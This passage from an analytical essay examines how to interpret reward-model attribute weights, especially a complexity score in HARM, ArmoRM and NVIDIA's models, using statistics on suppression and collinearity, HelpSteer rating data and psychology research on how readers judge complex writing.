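HARM's formulas use ArmoRM's scores as they are, and Vecchi and colleagues don't mention standardising them when describing how they computed importance. If the complexity score varies less than the others, it would need a large weight just to have an ordinary influence. It could also vary more, and then the weight would understate its influence.

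### Scores that overlap

Several of ArmoRM's scores, such as the two for helpfulness, have similar meanings. If two scores were identical, weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4 would all give the same totals, so no amount of data could distinguish between them. Strong correlation between scores causes a milder form of this problem, called collinearity, in which the data determine the sum of the two weights well but the split between them poorly.

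When two standardised scores have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The factor is 5.3 when r is 0.9, and about 50 when r is 0.99. Collinearity may be why one of HARM's two helpfulness scores has among the highest weights and the other has among the lowest.

HARM's large dataset shrinks these errors, but models with different weights can still be about equally accurate. The ten best training settings that Vecchi and colleagues tried had test accuracies between 0.802 and 0.806, although some ignored tier 2 and others relied on it for all their offensive pairs. If complexity ranked high in all ten, its weight would probably not be an accident of one training run, but the published figure shows only the best model.

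### Suppression

A score can also get a large weight because it cancels an unwanted part of another score. Suppose depth and length vary independently across explanations. The complexity score is depth plus length, the verbosity score is length, and appeal equals depth. Since depth equals complexity minus verbosity, a weight of +1 on complexity and −1 on verbosity predicts appeal perfectly.

| Explanation | Depth | Length | Complexity score | Verbosity score | Total |
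|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deep and long | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Shallow and long | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Verbosity has as large a weight as complexity, although length makes no difference to anyone. The two deep explanations get the same total because extra length raises the verbosity and complexity scores equally, and the effects cancel. The −1 on verbosity therefore doesn't show that the model penalises long explanations.

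Statisticians call verbosity a suppressor here. It is uncorrelated with appeal, but it improves the prediction by removing length from the complexity score. On its own, the complexity score would have a weight of 0.5, because half of its variance is irrelevant to appeal. Adding the verbosity score doubles that weight to 1.

A suppressor weight is large only when length heavily contaminates the complexity score. If the score were depth plus a tenth of length, the weight on verbosity would be only −0.1.

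*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings. In its example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so the two sensors get equally strong weights. A surgeon who used the weights to locate the brain signal could cut in the wrong place.

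In another of their examples, the sensor with no information about the task gets twice the weight of the informative one. The informative sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the right answer, and the other has 0.04. Combining them in a 1-to-2 ratio raises the correlation to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors each. The weights of an ordinary classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true location of the signal. Penalising large weights, a standard way to get simpler models, raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76. The classifiers gave large weights to an area with no task-related activity so consistently that those weights would have passed a significance test. Finding the same weight in repeated training runs therefore rules out chance but not suppression.

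Complexity itself could be the suppressor. A brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives an example in which one input is the target minus noise, the other is the noise, and both get a weight of +1. Similarly, a helpfulness score might equal appeal minus surface complexity, because the model that produces it gives hard prose lower scores. Adding the complexity score back would recover appeal exactly. Complexity would get a weight of +1, the same as helpfulness gets, but that weight would be an artefact of the penalty in the helpfulness score, and ornate wording would have no effect on the total.

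The remedy that Haufe and colleagues propose is to look at how each input varies with the model's output, instead of at its weight. For a linear model, this means multiplying the covariance matrix of the inputs by the weights. In the example with depth and length, complexity has a variance of 2, verbosity has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1, so the results are

complexity: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

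verbosity: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The zero is correct because verbosity is unrelated to appeal. The same calculation also gives zero for complexity in the example where complexity only corrects the helpfulness score. Researchers could similarly check which attribute scores rise with HARM's total across explanations of the same post.

A zero covariance doesn't prove a variable is irrelevant. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses a medical example in which 50% of patients die with or without the treatment, and an association between treatment and death appears only when the analysis includes the patients' sex. Covariances also can't separate two features that usually occur together, such as depth and difficult wording.

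More elaborate methods for explaining machine-learning models also have trouble with suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many popular methods on data whose important features were known in advance, and found that they often marked suppressors as important. The paper counts this as an error because it defines an important feature as one with a statistical link to the target. That definition suits a surgeon, but an auditor of a reward model needs to know what affects the score. The model uses the suppressor, so changing a text's verbosity score without changing its complexity score would change its total.

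Suppression also makes it more important whether ArmoRM's raw scores or its verbosity-corrected ones are used. In the first example, the correction would subtract all of the verbosity from the complexity score, leaving only depth. A model trained on corrected scores would give verbosity a weight of 0, and one trained on raw scores would give it −1, but both would rank every explanation the same way. The coefficient of −0.109 on verbosity in ArmoRM's demonstration must come from this subtraction, since the gate's own weights can't be negative.

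### A score that stands in for an unmeasured feature

Now suppose that people care only about whether an explanation names the targeted group. Let G be +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, with half of the explanations in each category, so that G has a variance of 1. Appeal equals G, but the reward model has no score for naming groups. It has only a complexity score:

C = 0.5 × G + noise

The noise is independent of G and has a variance of 0.25. Explanations that name the group average 0.5 on complexity and the others average −0.5. With a single score, the best weight is its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. The covariance of C and G is 0.5, and the variance of C is 0.5² × 1 + 0.25 = 0.5, so

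weight = 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.0

Complexity gets a weight of 1.0 in the example, although reasoning has no role in it. If the model also had a score for G, the weight on G would be 1 and the weight on complexity would be 0. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, where the weight on one score includes the effect of a related score that was left out of the model.

By the same calculation, complexity would get a weight of 1.0 if G measured reasoning depth, because complexity would track depth. It would also get 1.0 if people liked complex wording for its own sake, so that appeal was equal to C. The stand-in, depth and shortcut readings can therefore all produce the same weight, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

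A weight learned because complexity accompanies something useful can still reward useless complexity. In the example, an explanation that names the group has a complexity score 1.0 higher on average than one that doesn't. If the noise comes from word choice, a writer could get the same gain without naming anyone, by adding long words until the complexity score rises by 1.0.

### Why an adjusted weight is not an effect

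Analysts often put correlated variables in one model so that each weight describes one variable with the others held constant. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) shows that it is a mistake to read all of these weights as the same kind of effect. The name refers to the second table in many medical papers, which lists the adjusted estimates for the exposure under study alongside those for age, sex and other background variables.

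One example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. Smoking and age might affect both HIV infection and stroke, so the model includes HIV, smoking and age. If there is no other confounding, the coefficient on HIV measures its total effect on stroke risk. The coefficient on smoking leaves out part of smoking's effect, because smoking in this example also affects the risk of HIV infection, and the model holds HIV constant. The coefficient on age leaves out any effect that works through smoking or HIV.

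Suppose there is also an unmeasured factor that affects both smoking and strokes. The coefficient on HIV is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the factor's only connection to HIV. The coefficient on smoking is now biased, because it includes some of the factor's effect. The coefficient on age is biased too, because age and the factor, though unrelated in the whole population, become related among people who smoke the same amount. For example, if older people tend to smoke more, a young heavy smoker is more likely than an old one to have some other reason for smoking.

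A model can therefore estimate one variable's effect correctly and get the rest wrong. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on regression that also considers machine learning, concludes that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model.

A list of 19 attribute weights invites the same mistake. In a linear reward model, the complexity weight is the effect of raising the complexity score while the other 18 stay fixed, but there may be no way to rewrite a text that does this. The effect of an actual rewrite is

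change in total = sum of (weight × change in score), over all 19 attributes

Suppose complexity has a weight of 10 and coherence a weight of 15. If adding jargon raises the complexity score by 0.2 and lowers the coherence score by 0.1, the total rises by 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, not by the 2.0 we would predict from the complexity weight alone.

Researchers can measure how jargon affects the reward model's score by changing the jargon in a text and running the model again. How jargon affects people's preferences is harder to learn, because in existing data the explanations with more jargon also differ in other ways. A model can therefore predict preferences well and still attribute them to the wrong features.

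### The effect of complexity in HARM

HARM isn't linear, so even with the other 18 scores fixed, the effect of complexity depends on the explanation. The formulas that Vecchi and colleagues give make it possible to work out this effect. For one expert, let v be an attribute's score, g its gate, w its scoring weight and G the number in the gating matrix that connects the complexity score to that gate. The subscript c stands for complexity. For a small increase in the complexity score, the expert's score changes at the rate

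r = w_c × g_c + sum over all 19 attributes of [w × v × g × (1 − g) × G]

The first part is the direct effect, and the sum is the effect of opening or closing the gates. Complexity also changes how much each expert counts. If E₁ and E₂ are the scores of the harmless and offensive experts, and m₁ and m₂ are the weights that connect complexity to their shares, the HARM score changes at the rate

β × [p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₁p₂ × (m₂ − m₁) × (E₂ − E₁)]

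Suppose an offensive expert has a gate of 0.5 and a scoring weight of 20 for complexity. The direct effect of complexity is then 20 × 0.5 = 10. Suppose also that a higher complexity score partly closes the gate on coherence, with G = −2, and that coherence has a score of 0.7, a gate of 0.5 and a scoring weight of 20. This adds an indirect effect of 20 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2) = −7. If complexity has no effect on the other gates, the expert's total response to complexity is 3.

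If this expert's share is 0.8 and the harmless expert doesn't respond to complexity, they contribute 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 together. If m₂ − m₁ is 1.5 and the offensive expert's score is 10 points higher, the shift in shares adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 10 = 2.4. The whole effect is then 4.8 before scaling by β, compared with 8 from the direct effect alone. If G were −4 instead of −2, the whole effect would be −0.8, so a higher complexity score would lower the HARM score despite the scoring weight of 20.

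These values are invented, but the gating matrices contain most of the model's parameters (2 × 19 × 19 = 722 of 841). The scoring weights account for only 38.

The importance measure in the HARM paper also has a scaling problem, because it averages gating weights with scoring weights. Doubling every scoring weight and halving β would leave every HARM score the same but could change which attribute looks more important. Suppose attribute A has a gating weight of 0.4 and a scoring weight of 1.0, while attribute B has a gating weight of 1.0 and a scoring weight of 0.6. Their averages are 0.7 and 0.8, so B ranks higher. After the doubling, the averages are 1.2 and 1.1, so A ranks higher. Putting both kinds of weight on a common scale first would prevent this, but the HARM paper doesn't mention doing so.

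The linear variant has no gates or experts, so it avoids these complications, but its weights would still be subject to the problems of scale, suppression and omitted variables.

### What the weights do establish

In a linear model, an attribute with a weight of zero doesn't affect the total score, so an auditor can rule it out as a direct source of bias. Given the attribute scores of two texts, an auditor can also use the weights to calculate exactly how much each attribute contributed to the difference between their totals. A large standardised weight on complexity means that a text could gain a lot from a higher complexity score if its other scores didn't change, so complexity is a good place to look for shortcuts.

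If accuracy fell after retraining the model without the complexity score, that score must contain information about the training preferences that the other 18 scores lack. The weights don't show this, and even retraining wouldn't make clear what the information was about. Haufe and colleagues are similarly modest in concluding that nonzero weights on both of their sensors show only that the signal is present in at least one.

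To choose between the readings, researchers need to know which properties of a text move the complexity score and which features the training data reward. The table gives the predictions of each reading in its pure form. The first three rows cover what happens to the part of the total score that comes from complexity when a text is changed. The other rows cover what happens to the standardised weight on complexity when a linear model is refitted with different inputs.

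| Observation | Depth | Shortcut | Stand-in (named group) | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder wording, same reasoning | Little change | Rises | Little change | Change is small, or other scores cancel it |
| Better reasoning, equally hard wording, same groups named | Rises | Little change | Little change | Change is small, or other scores cancel it |
| Group named, reasoning no better, equally hard wording | Little change | Little change | Rises | Change is small, or other scores cancel it |
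| Add a rating of reasoning depth | Weight falls | Weight stays large | Weight stays large | No clear prediction |
| Add a measure of surface complexity | Weight stays large | Weight falls | Weight stays large | No clear prediction |
| Add a score for naming the group | Weight stays large | Weight stays large | Weight falls | No clear prediction |
| Remove scores that overlap with complexity | Weight stays large | Weight stays large | Weight stays large | Weight may shrink or change sign |

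Real models may fit more than one column. In the example with the named group, half of the variance in the complexity score came from naming the group and half from noise. If the noise was word choice, the score would rise when a writer named the group or used harder words. Adding a separate score for naming the group would reduce the complexity score's weight to zero. This would seem to confirm the stand-in reading, but the original model would still reward harder words.

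## Complexity scores in other reward models and preference datasets

Like HARM, some other reward models put a large positive weight on complexity. NVIDIA, which collected the HelpSteer ratings behind ArmoRM's complexity score, recommends a positive weight on complexity in two of its own reward models. In the human ratings used to train those models, however, complexity is only weakly related to helpfulness.

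### Complexity and helpfulness in human ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the HelpSteer project with stronger chatbots and stricter quality control. At least three people rated each answer, compared with one in HelpSteer, and the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations. The finished dataset has 21,362 rated answers, two for each prompt. Complexity is again mostly a rating of wording, and the annotators' guidelines list it as "Simple vs. Complex Language".

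The table gives each attribute's Pearson correlation with helpfulness. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Number of characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

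Squaring an attribute's correlation with helpfulness gives the share of the variance in helpfulness that the attribute can account for by itself. Complexity accounts for 5.6% in HelpSteer and 3.3% in HelpSteer2, while correctness accounts for 73% and 89%.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the lower correlations that complexity and verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 annotators less. This seems right for verbosity, but the evidence is weaker for complexity. Complexity ratings varied less in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, and helpfulness ratings varied more. If we allow for both differences, each extra point of complexity went with 0.28 more points of helpfulness in HelpSteer and 0.33 in HelpSteer2. The figure for verbosity fell from 0.27 to 0.10.

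In the original HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues also used linear regression to predict helpfulness from the other four attributes. All four contributions were statistically significant, and together they explained 73.0% of the variance. But correctness alone explains 72.7% (its correlation with helpfulness, 0.8525, squared), so complexity, coherence and verbosity add only about 0.3 percentage points between them. With 37,120 rated answers, even a tiny contribution can be statistically significant. Once correctness is known, an answer's complexity rating adds almost nothing to a prediction of how helpful people found it.

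A defender of the depth reading could reply that the correctness rating already includes the benefits of good reasoning, since annotators also had to judge whether an answer was complete. Complexity might then be a sign of depth even though it adds nothing to correctness. In that case complexity should at least rise with correctness, and the published figures limit how closely it can. If two attributes have correlations of a and b with helpfulness, their correlation with each other must lie between

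ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For complexity and correctness in HelpSteer2, this formula gives a possible correlation between −0.16 and 0.50, so complexity could be moderately related to correctness but can't be a close substitute for it. The formula doesn't usefully narrow the correlation between complexity and verbosity, because both correlate so weakly with helpfulness that almost any value is possible.

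Noise in the ratings also lowers these correlations. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the finished dataset it was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for complexity, the lowest of the five attributes. The standard correction for noise divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

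0.18 ÷ √(0.43 × 0.79) = 0.31

This is probably too high, because combined ratings from several annotators are more reliable than one person's. Noise can therefore partly explain why the relationship is weak, but even a perfectly measured complexity rating would still be a weak predictor of helpfulness.

The noise may be worse in ArmoRM, which learned to score complexity from HelpSteer, where only one annotator rated each response. In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators on complexity was just 0.29 before NVIDIA and its contractor clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators.

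One experiment suggests that the complexity ratings contain useful information. In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues retrained their steerable chatbot several times, each time leaving out the ratings for one attribute. They had GPT-4 score each version's answers from 1 to 10 and used TruthfulQA to test factual accuracy.

| Ratings left out | GPT-4's mark | Factual accuracy | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
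|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 8.7 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 8.0 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 8.3 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 8.3 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 9.0 |

Without the complexity ratings, the chatbot wrote simpler prose and did worse on both tests. This is only weak evidence that the ratings measure depth, because a drop in accuracy doesn't reliably show what the missing attribute measures. Leaving out verbosity lowered factual accuracy more than leaving out correctness did. GPT-4 may also have given higher marks to sophisticated prose for its own sake.

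### NVIDIA's recommended weights

NVIDIA trained two reward models on HelpSteer2, *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* and *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, which differ mainly in size. Each returns five attribute scores, usually between 0 and 4. For a single score, NVIDIA recommends multiplying each of the five by a fixed weight and adding the results. The last two columns below adjust each weight for the standard deviation of that attribute's human ratings in HelpSteer2.

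| Attribute | Llama3-70B weight | Nemotron-4 weight | Llama3-70B, adjusted | Nemotron-4, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The adjusted figures are rough because a model's predicted ratings usually vary less than people's ratings, especially for an attribute as noisy as complexity.

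Complexity has a positive weight and verbosity a negative one in both models. In Nemotron-4, complexity has the second-largest raw weight, ahead of helpfulness. This ranking exaggerates its importance because helpfulness and correctness nearly duplicate each other in HelpSteer2, so how the weight is divided between them means little. Together, they have four to five times the influence of complexity.

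On the download pages for both models, NVIDIA defines complexity as the "intellectual depth required to write response". Someone who didn't know that the annotators had mostly rated wording would think the weight of 0.55 rewards depth.

NVIDIA doesn't explain on either page how it chose the weights, but the HelpSteer2 paper contains a strong clue. In it, Wang and colleagues describe a "goodness score":

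goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose these weights to best separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones in RewardBench. The same three numbers appear in the recommended weights for the Llama3-70B model, so its weights on complexity and verbosity probably came from tuning on RewardBench too. If so, those weights reflect which answers are preferred in RewardBench, and the HelpSteer2 annotators may not have valued complexity at all.

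The researchers trained chatbots by reinforcement learning on the goodness score, which leaves out complexity and verbosity. They also trained chatbots to write to requested attribute levels, and found that asking for a 2 out of 4 on complexity and verbosity produced better answers than asking for a 4. They attribute this to HelpSteer2's answers already being much longer and more complex than HelpSteer's. A fixed positive weight can't represent a preference for moderate complexity. With a weight of 0.55, raising the complexity score from 2 to 4 always adds 1.1 points if the other scores stay the same.

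### Positive complexity with negative verbosity

With the Llama3-70B weights, an answer that scores one mark higher on both complexity and verbosity gains only 0.15 points, compared with 0.55 if only its complexity score rises. The formula therefore favors answers that use more advanced language or show more expertise without becoming wordier.

Density can be a sign of good thinking, because someone who understands a subject can often explain more of it in fewer words. But replacing plain words with ornate ones also makes a text denser in this sense. The two explanations of the post about women drivers have 24 words each. If they received the same verbosity score, any increase in the ornate version's complexity score would count in full.

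This shortcut would work best on rewrites that leave the content intact, because losses in correctness and helpfulness can outweigh the gain from complexity. Suppose harder wording raises complexity by one mark but makes an answer less accurate, lowering its correctness score by half a mark. The Llama3-70B total still rises by 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. If helpfulness also falls by half a mark, which is likely given how closely it is related to correctness, the total drops by 0.175 instead.

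The opposite signs could also come from suppression, in which one score gets a weight for removing an unwanted part of another. HelpSteer2's own correlations are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose we predict helpfulness from complexity and verbosity alone, after putting all three on a common scale. If r is the correlation between complexity and verbosity, the best weights are

complexity weight = (0.18 − 0.06r) ÷ (1 − r²)

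verbosity weight = (0.06 − 0.18r) ÷ (1 − r²)

| Correlation between complexity and verbosity | Complexity weight | Verbosity weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | −0.23 |

The verbosity weight becomes negative when r exceeds one third, even though more verbose answers in HelpSteer2 were, on average, slightly more helpful. The complexity weight can double without any change in how complexity relates to helpfulness. A developer who saw only the last row could easily conclude that people like complex answers and dislike verbose ones.

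The size of the overlap between the two scores in practice is less certain. An unreviewed audit of ArmoRM, which an online forum rejected under its rule against AI-written text, found a correlation of 0.77 between the model's complexity and verbosity scores. In the same audit, the complexity score picked the preferred answer at chance level on RewardBench but correctly ranked 86% of 35 pairs chosen to differ in annotated complexity.

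NVIDIA may have intended, in part, to remove the influence of length. Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately lets their models distinguish length from quality. If so, the negative weight on verbosity is a correction and doesn't necessarily mean that people disliked detail. Some of the positive weight on complexity could then compensate for the verbosity penalty, which also lowers the scores of complex answers that happen to be wordy.

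NVIDIA's later reward model, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, combines Bradley-Terry training with training on attribute ratings and returns a single score. It has no visible weight for complexity, so an auditor would have to test the model on texts to find out whether it rewards complexity.

### Measuring features from the outside

An auditor can also label texts for features of interest and see which labels go with high rewards. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They used HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 pairs of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful version. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation for 19 features, marking each as present or absent. The researchers then fitted a regression:

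reward = baseline for the prompt + sum of (imprint × feature) + error

A feature's "imprint" is the estimated difference in reward between a text that has the feature and one that doesn't, with the other features held constant. Since each prompt has its own baseline, a prompt that attracts high rewards can't inflate the imprints. To limit collinearity, the researchers also dropped any feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variance.

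Eloquence is the feature in their results closest to complexity. They compared the reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF.

| Feature | Imprint before | Imprint after |
|---|---|---|
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |

The rewards of both versions span about 14 points, so the two columns are roughly comparable. Before training on HH-RLHF, the model gave considerably higher rewards to eloquent text and lower rewards to harmless text. Afterwards, eloquence raised the reward about two fifths as much as harmlessness did. The earlier version was trained on question answering, summaries and synthetic instructions, so much of the reward for eloquence predates the HH-RLHF comparisons.

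Eloquence is only loosely related to complexity, since plain writing can be eloquent and convoluted writing usually isn't. GPT-4 Turbo might also have called a text eloquent partly because it was well reasoned. The regression holds helpfulness constant, but only as a yes-or-no label, so an eloquent text may still be more insightful than another text with the same label. The imprint of 0.81 could therefore include a reward for better reasoning.

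Revel and colleagues also looked at the 26% of pairs in which the trained reward model preferred the answer that people had rejected. Such disagreements were more likely when the rejected answer had a positive feature such as eloquence. The model may have overvalued good style in those cases, but the disagreements don't show that rewarding eloquence is a mistake, because any feature the model rewards will sometimes lead it to prefer an answer that people rejected for another reason.

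How well an attribute predicts people's choices also depends on which answers are being compared. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark for answers tailored to individual users, includes a test with another reward model that predicts the five HelpSteer2 attributes. On the easy questions, which often pair a general answer with a personalised one, the verbosity score was very good at identifying the answer that people chose. On harder questions, no single attribute was enough to identify it, and overall none of the five correlated much with people's choices. A developer who fitted weights to the easy questions would probably give verbosity a large weight, although people wanted an answer that suited the user.

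Researchers can also build features into a reward model themselves. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on HH-RLHF and gave them four extra inputs: the answer's length, whether it refuses the request, its toxicity, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. The score has three parts:

reward = text score + feature score + interaction score

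The text score comes from the language model's internal representation of the conversation. The interaction score lets a feature's effect depend on the text, so length could raise one answer's score and lower another's. Adding the features raised the area under the ROC curve from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of preferred and rejected answers. Oprea and Bâra found that the features had weak effects individually and mattered more in combination.

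None of the four features resembles complexity, so this model has no complexity weight. It could still reward long words and formal sentences through the text score, so a feature list that omits complexity doesn't show whether a reward model responds to it.

### Differences between the writers

HelpSteer2's answers, like the explanations in HARM's training data, differ in more than their wording. They came from language models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters and from some human writers, and the two answers to a prompt always came from different sources. If larger models reason better and also use more advanced vocabulary, complexity will correlate with helpfulness ratings even if annotators ignore wording.

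Adding more attributes to the regression would help only if one of them measured reasoning well. HelpSteer2 has ratings for correctness and coherence, but an answer can be correct and coherent without explaining why its claims are true. We therefore can't tell from HelpSteer2's correlations whether complexity tracks reasoning depth.

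## How human readers judge complex writing

Psychology experiments can separate wording from reasoning better than HelpSteer2's ratings do, by changing a text's wording while keeping its content, or by adding material that sounds sophisticated but explains nothing. In these experiments, readers' reactions depend on the kind of complexity. Needlessly long words tend to lower readers' opinion of an author, but irrelevant technical material impresses many readers, and people often prefer more detailed explanations.

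Reward models trained on human judgements can learn these preferences. Even HARM, whose training pairs came from a rule, could acquire them through ArmoRM's scores.

### Needlessly long words

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates in which 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, Oppenheimer took excerpts from six application essays for graduate study in English and replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. One version changed every such word that had a suitable longer synonym, and another changed every third one.

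Each of 71 students read one excerpt from an admissions essay, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in that decision. The decision and confidence rating were combined into a score from −7 to 7. The average score was 0.67 for the original excerpts, −0.17 for the moderately complex versions and −2.1 for the most complex ones.

An automatic thesaurus sometimes picks words that don't quite fit, so the students may have been reacting to mistakes. To check this, Oppenheimer did the reverse, replacing the many long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short synonyms. If clumsy substitution were the problem, the simplified version should have done worse. But 85 students rated its author as more intelligent, at 4.80 out of 7 compared with 4.26 for the original, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

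He also had 39 students read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Students who knew Descartes was the author rated his intelligence at 6.5 after the simpler translation and 5.6 after the more complex one. Among students who thought the author was anonymous, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.0.

Oppenheimer proposes that people find complex text harder to read and blame the author for the difficulty. As evidence, he found that 51 students rated an essay's author lower when the essay was in a hard-to-read font (4.04 against 4.50). But in a test with 27 other students, printing the text with low toner raised the author's rating from 4.0 to 5.0. He thinks these readers saw why the page was hard to read and overcorrected.

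The paper's statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports p < 0.05 for the main test in the admissions experiment, but the printed F value corresponds to a p of about 0.09. The main results of the font, dissertation and Descartes experiments are also at or just above 0.05 on an ordinary two-sided test. However, the results all point in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation for the whole set.

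The participants were also Stanford students, who could understand the harder words, and Oppenheimer limits his conclusion to *needless* complexity. A longer, more precise word might well improve a reader's opinion. Still, if a reward model scored the ornate explanation of the post about women drivers higher than the plain one, it would probably not match the preferences of readers like these.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations

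Readers react differently when the sophisticated part of a text seems to add information. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) had people rate explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one just repeats that people judge others' knowledge poorly. Some participants saw these explanations with an added remark that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuitry, which does nothing to explain it.

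The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. It also lowered the experts' ratings of good explanations.

In Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, 430 people with varying expertise rated slightly edited versions of the same materials online. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance. According to their fitted model, giving a real explanation instead of a restatement roughly doubles the odds of a higher rating. The effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience depends on the reader:

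- For people without a high-school diploma, it multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so it helps a text more than actually explaining the finding does.
- For postdocs, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields, it multiplies the odds by about 0.6, so it lowers the rating.

These two figures are rough because the model assumes the effect changes steadily over six levels of expertise, and the lowest level had only 37 people. Unlike the original study, this one found no sign that irrelevant neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones.

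Readers were also poor at telling explanations from restatements. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and restatements 0.20, and even some experts gave restatements a 2 or a 3. Ratings varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment with one or two texts could easily give a misleading result. For example, when Väth and colleagues tested a single finding on 887 university students over many years, irrelevant neuroscience *lowered* the good explanation's average from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2.

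By 2014, researchers disagreed over whether the seductive allure effect was real. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate it had largely failed, while *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* lists several successful replications. Part of the disagreement comes from treating neuroscience wording and pictures of brains as one effect. The pictures have little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. The wording has a more reliable effect, and *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* found that it raised readers' satisfaction with explanations independently of the length it added.

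Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) summarise their analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*. Adding neuroscience typically had a small or moderate effect on laypeople's satisfaction and sense of understanding, but it didn't improve their actual understanding. The effect was stronger when the same people could compare material with and without neuroscience. Annotators also compare directly when they choose between two chatbot answers, although those answers usually differ by more than one irrelevant sentence.

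Scurich and Shniderman found that readers judged a neuroscience study sound or unsound depending on whether its result agreed with what they already believed. Prior beliefs could similarly affect how annotators rank explanations of offensive posts, since an annotator may have decided whether a post is offensive before reading any explanation.

Mathematics can have the same appeal. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing and one on job seekers with criminal records. He added a sentence with an equation to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

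| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain is small, about 0.22 standard deviations. Experience reading research didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics might weaken it, but Eriksson didn't test this directly, and the groups could differ in other ways.

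In both sets of experiments, readers without the relevant training gave credit for material they couldn't evaluate. Oppenheimer's long words were different because the students could see that they added nothing to the essays. If an explanation of an offensive post mentions "intersectional power structures" without connecting them to the post, the phrase is more like the irrelevant neuroscience than like Oppenheimer's long words. Annotators might therefore rate the explanation higher, even if they didn't reward ornate synonyms.

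### How much explanation an event needs

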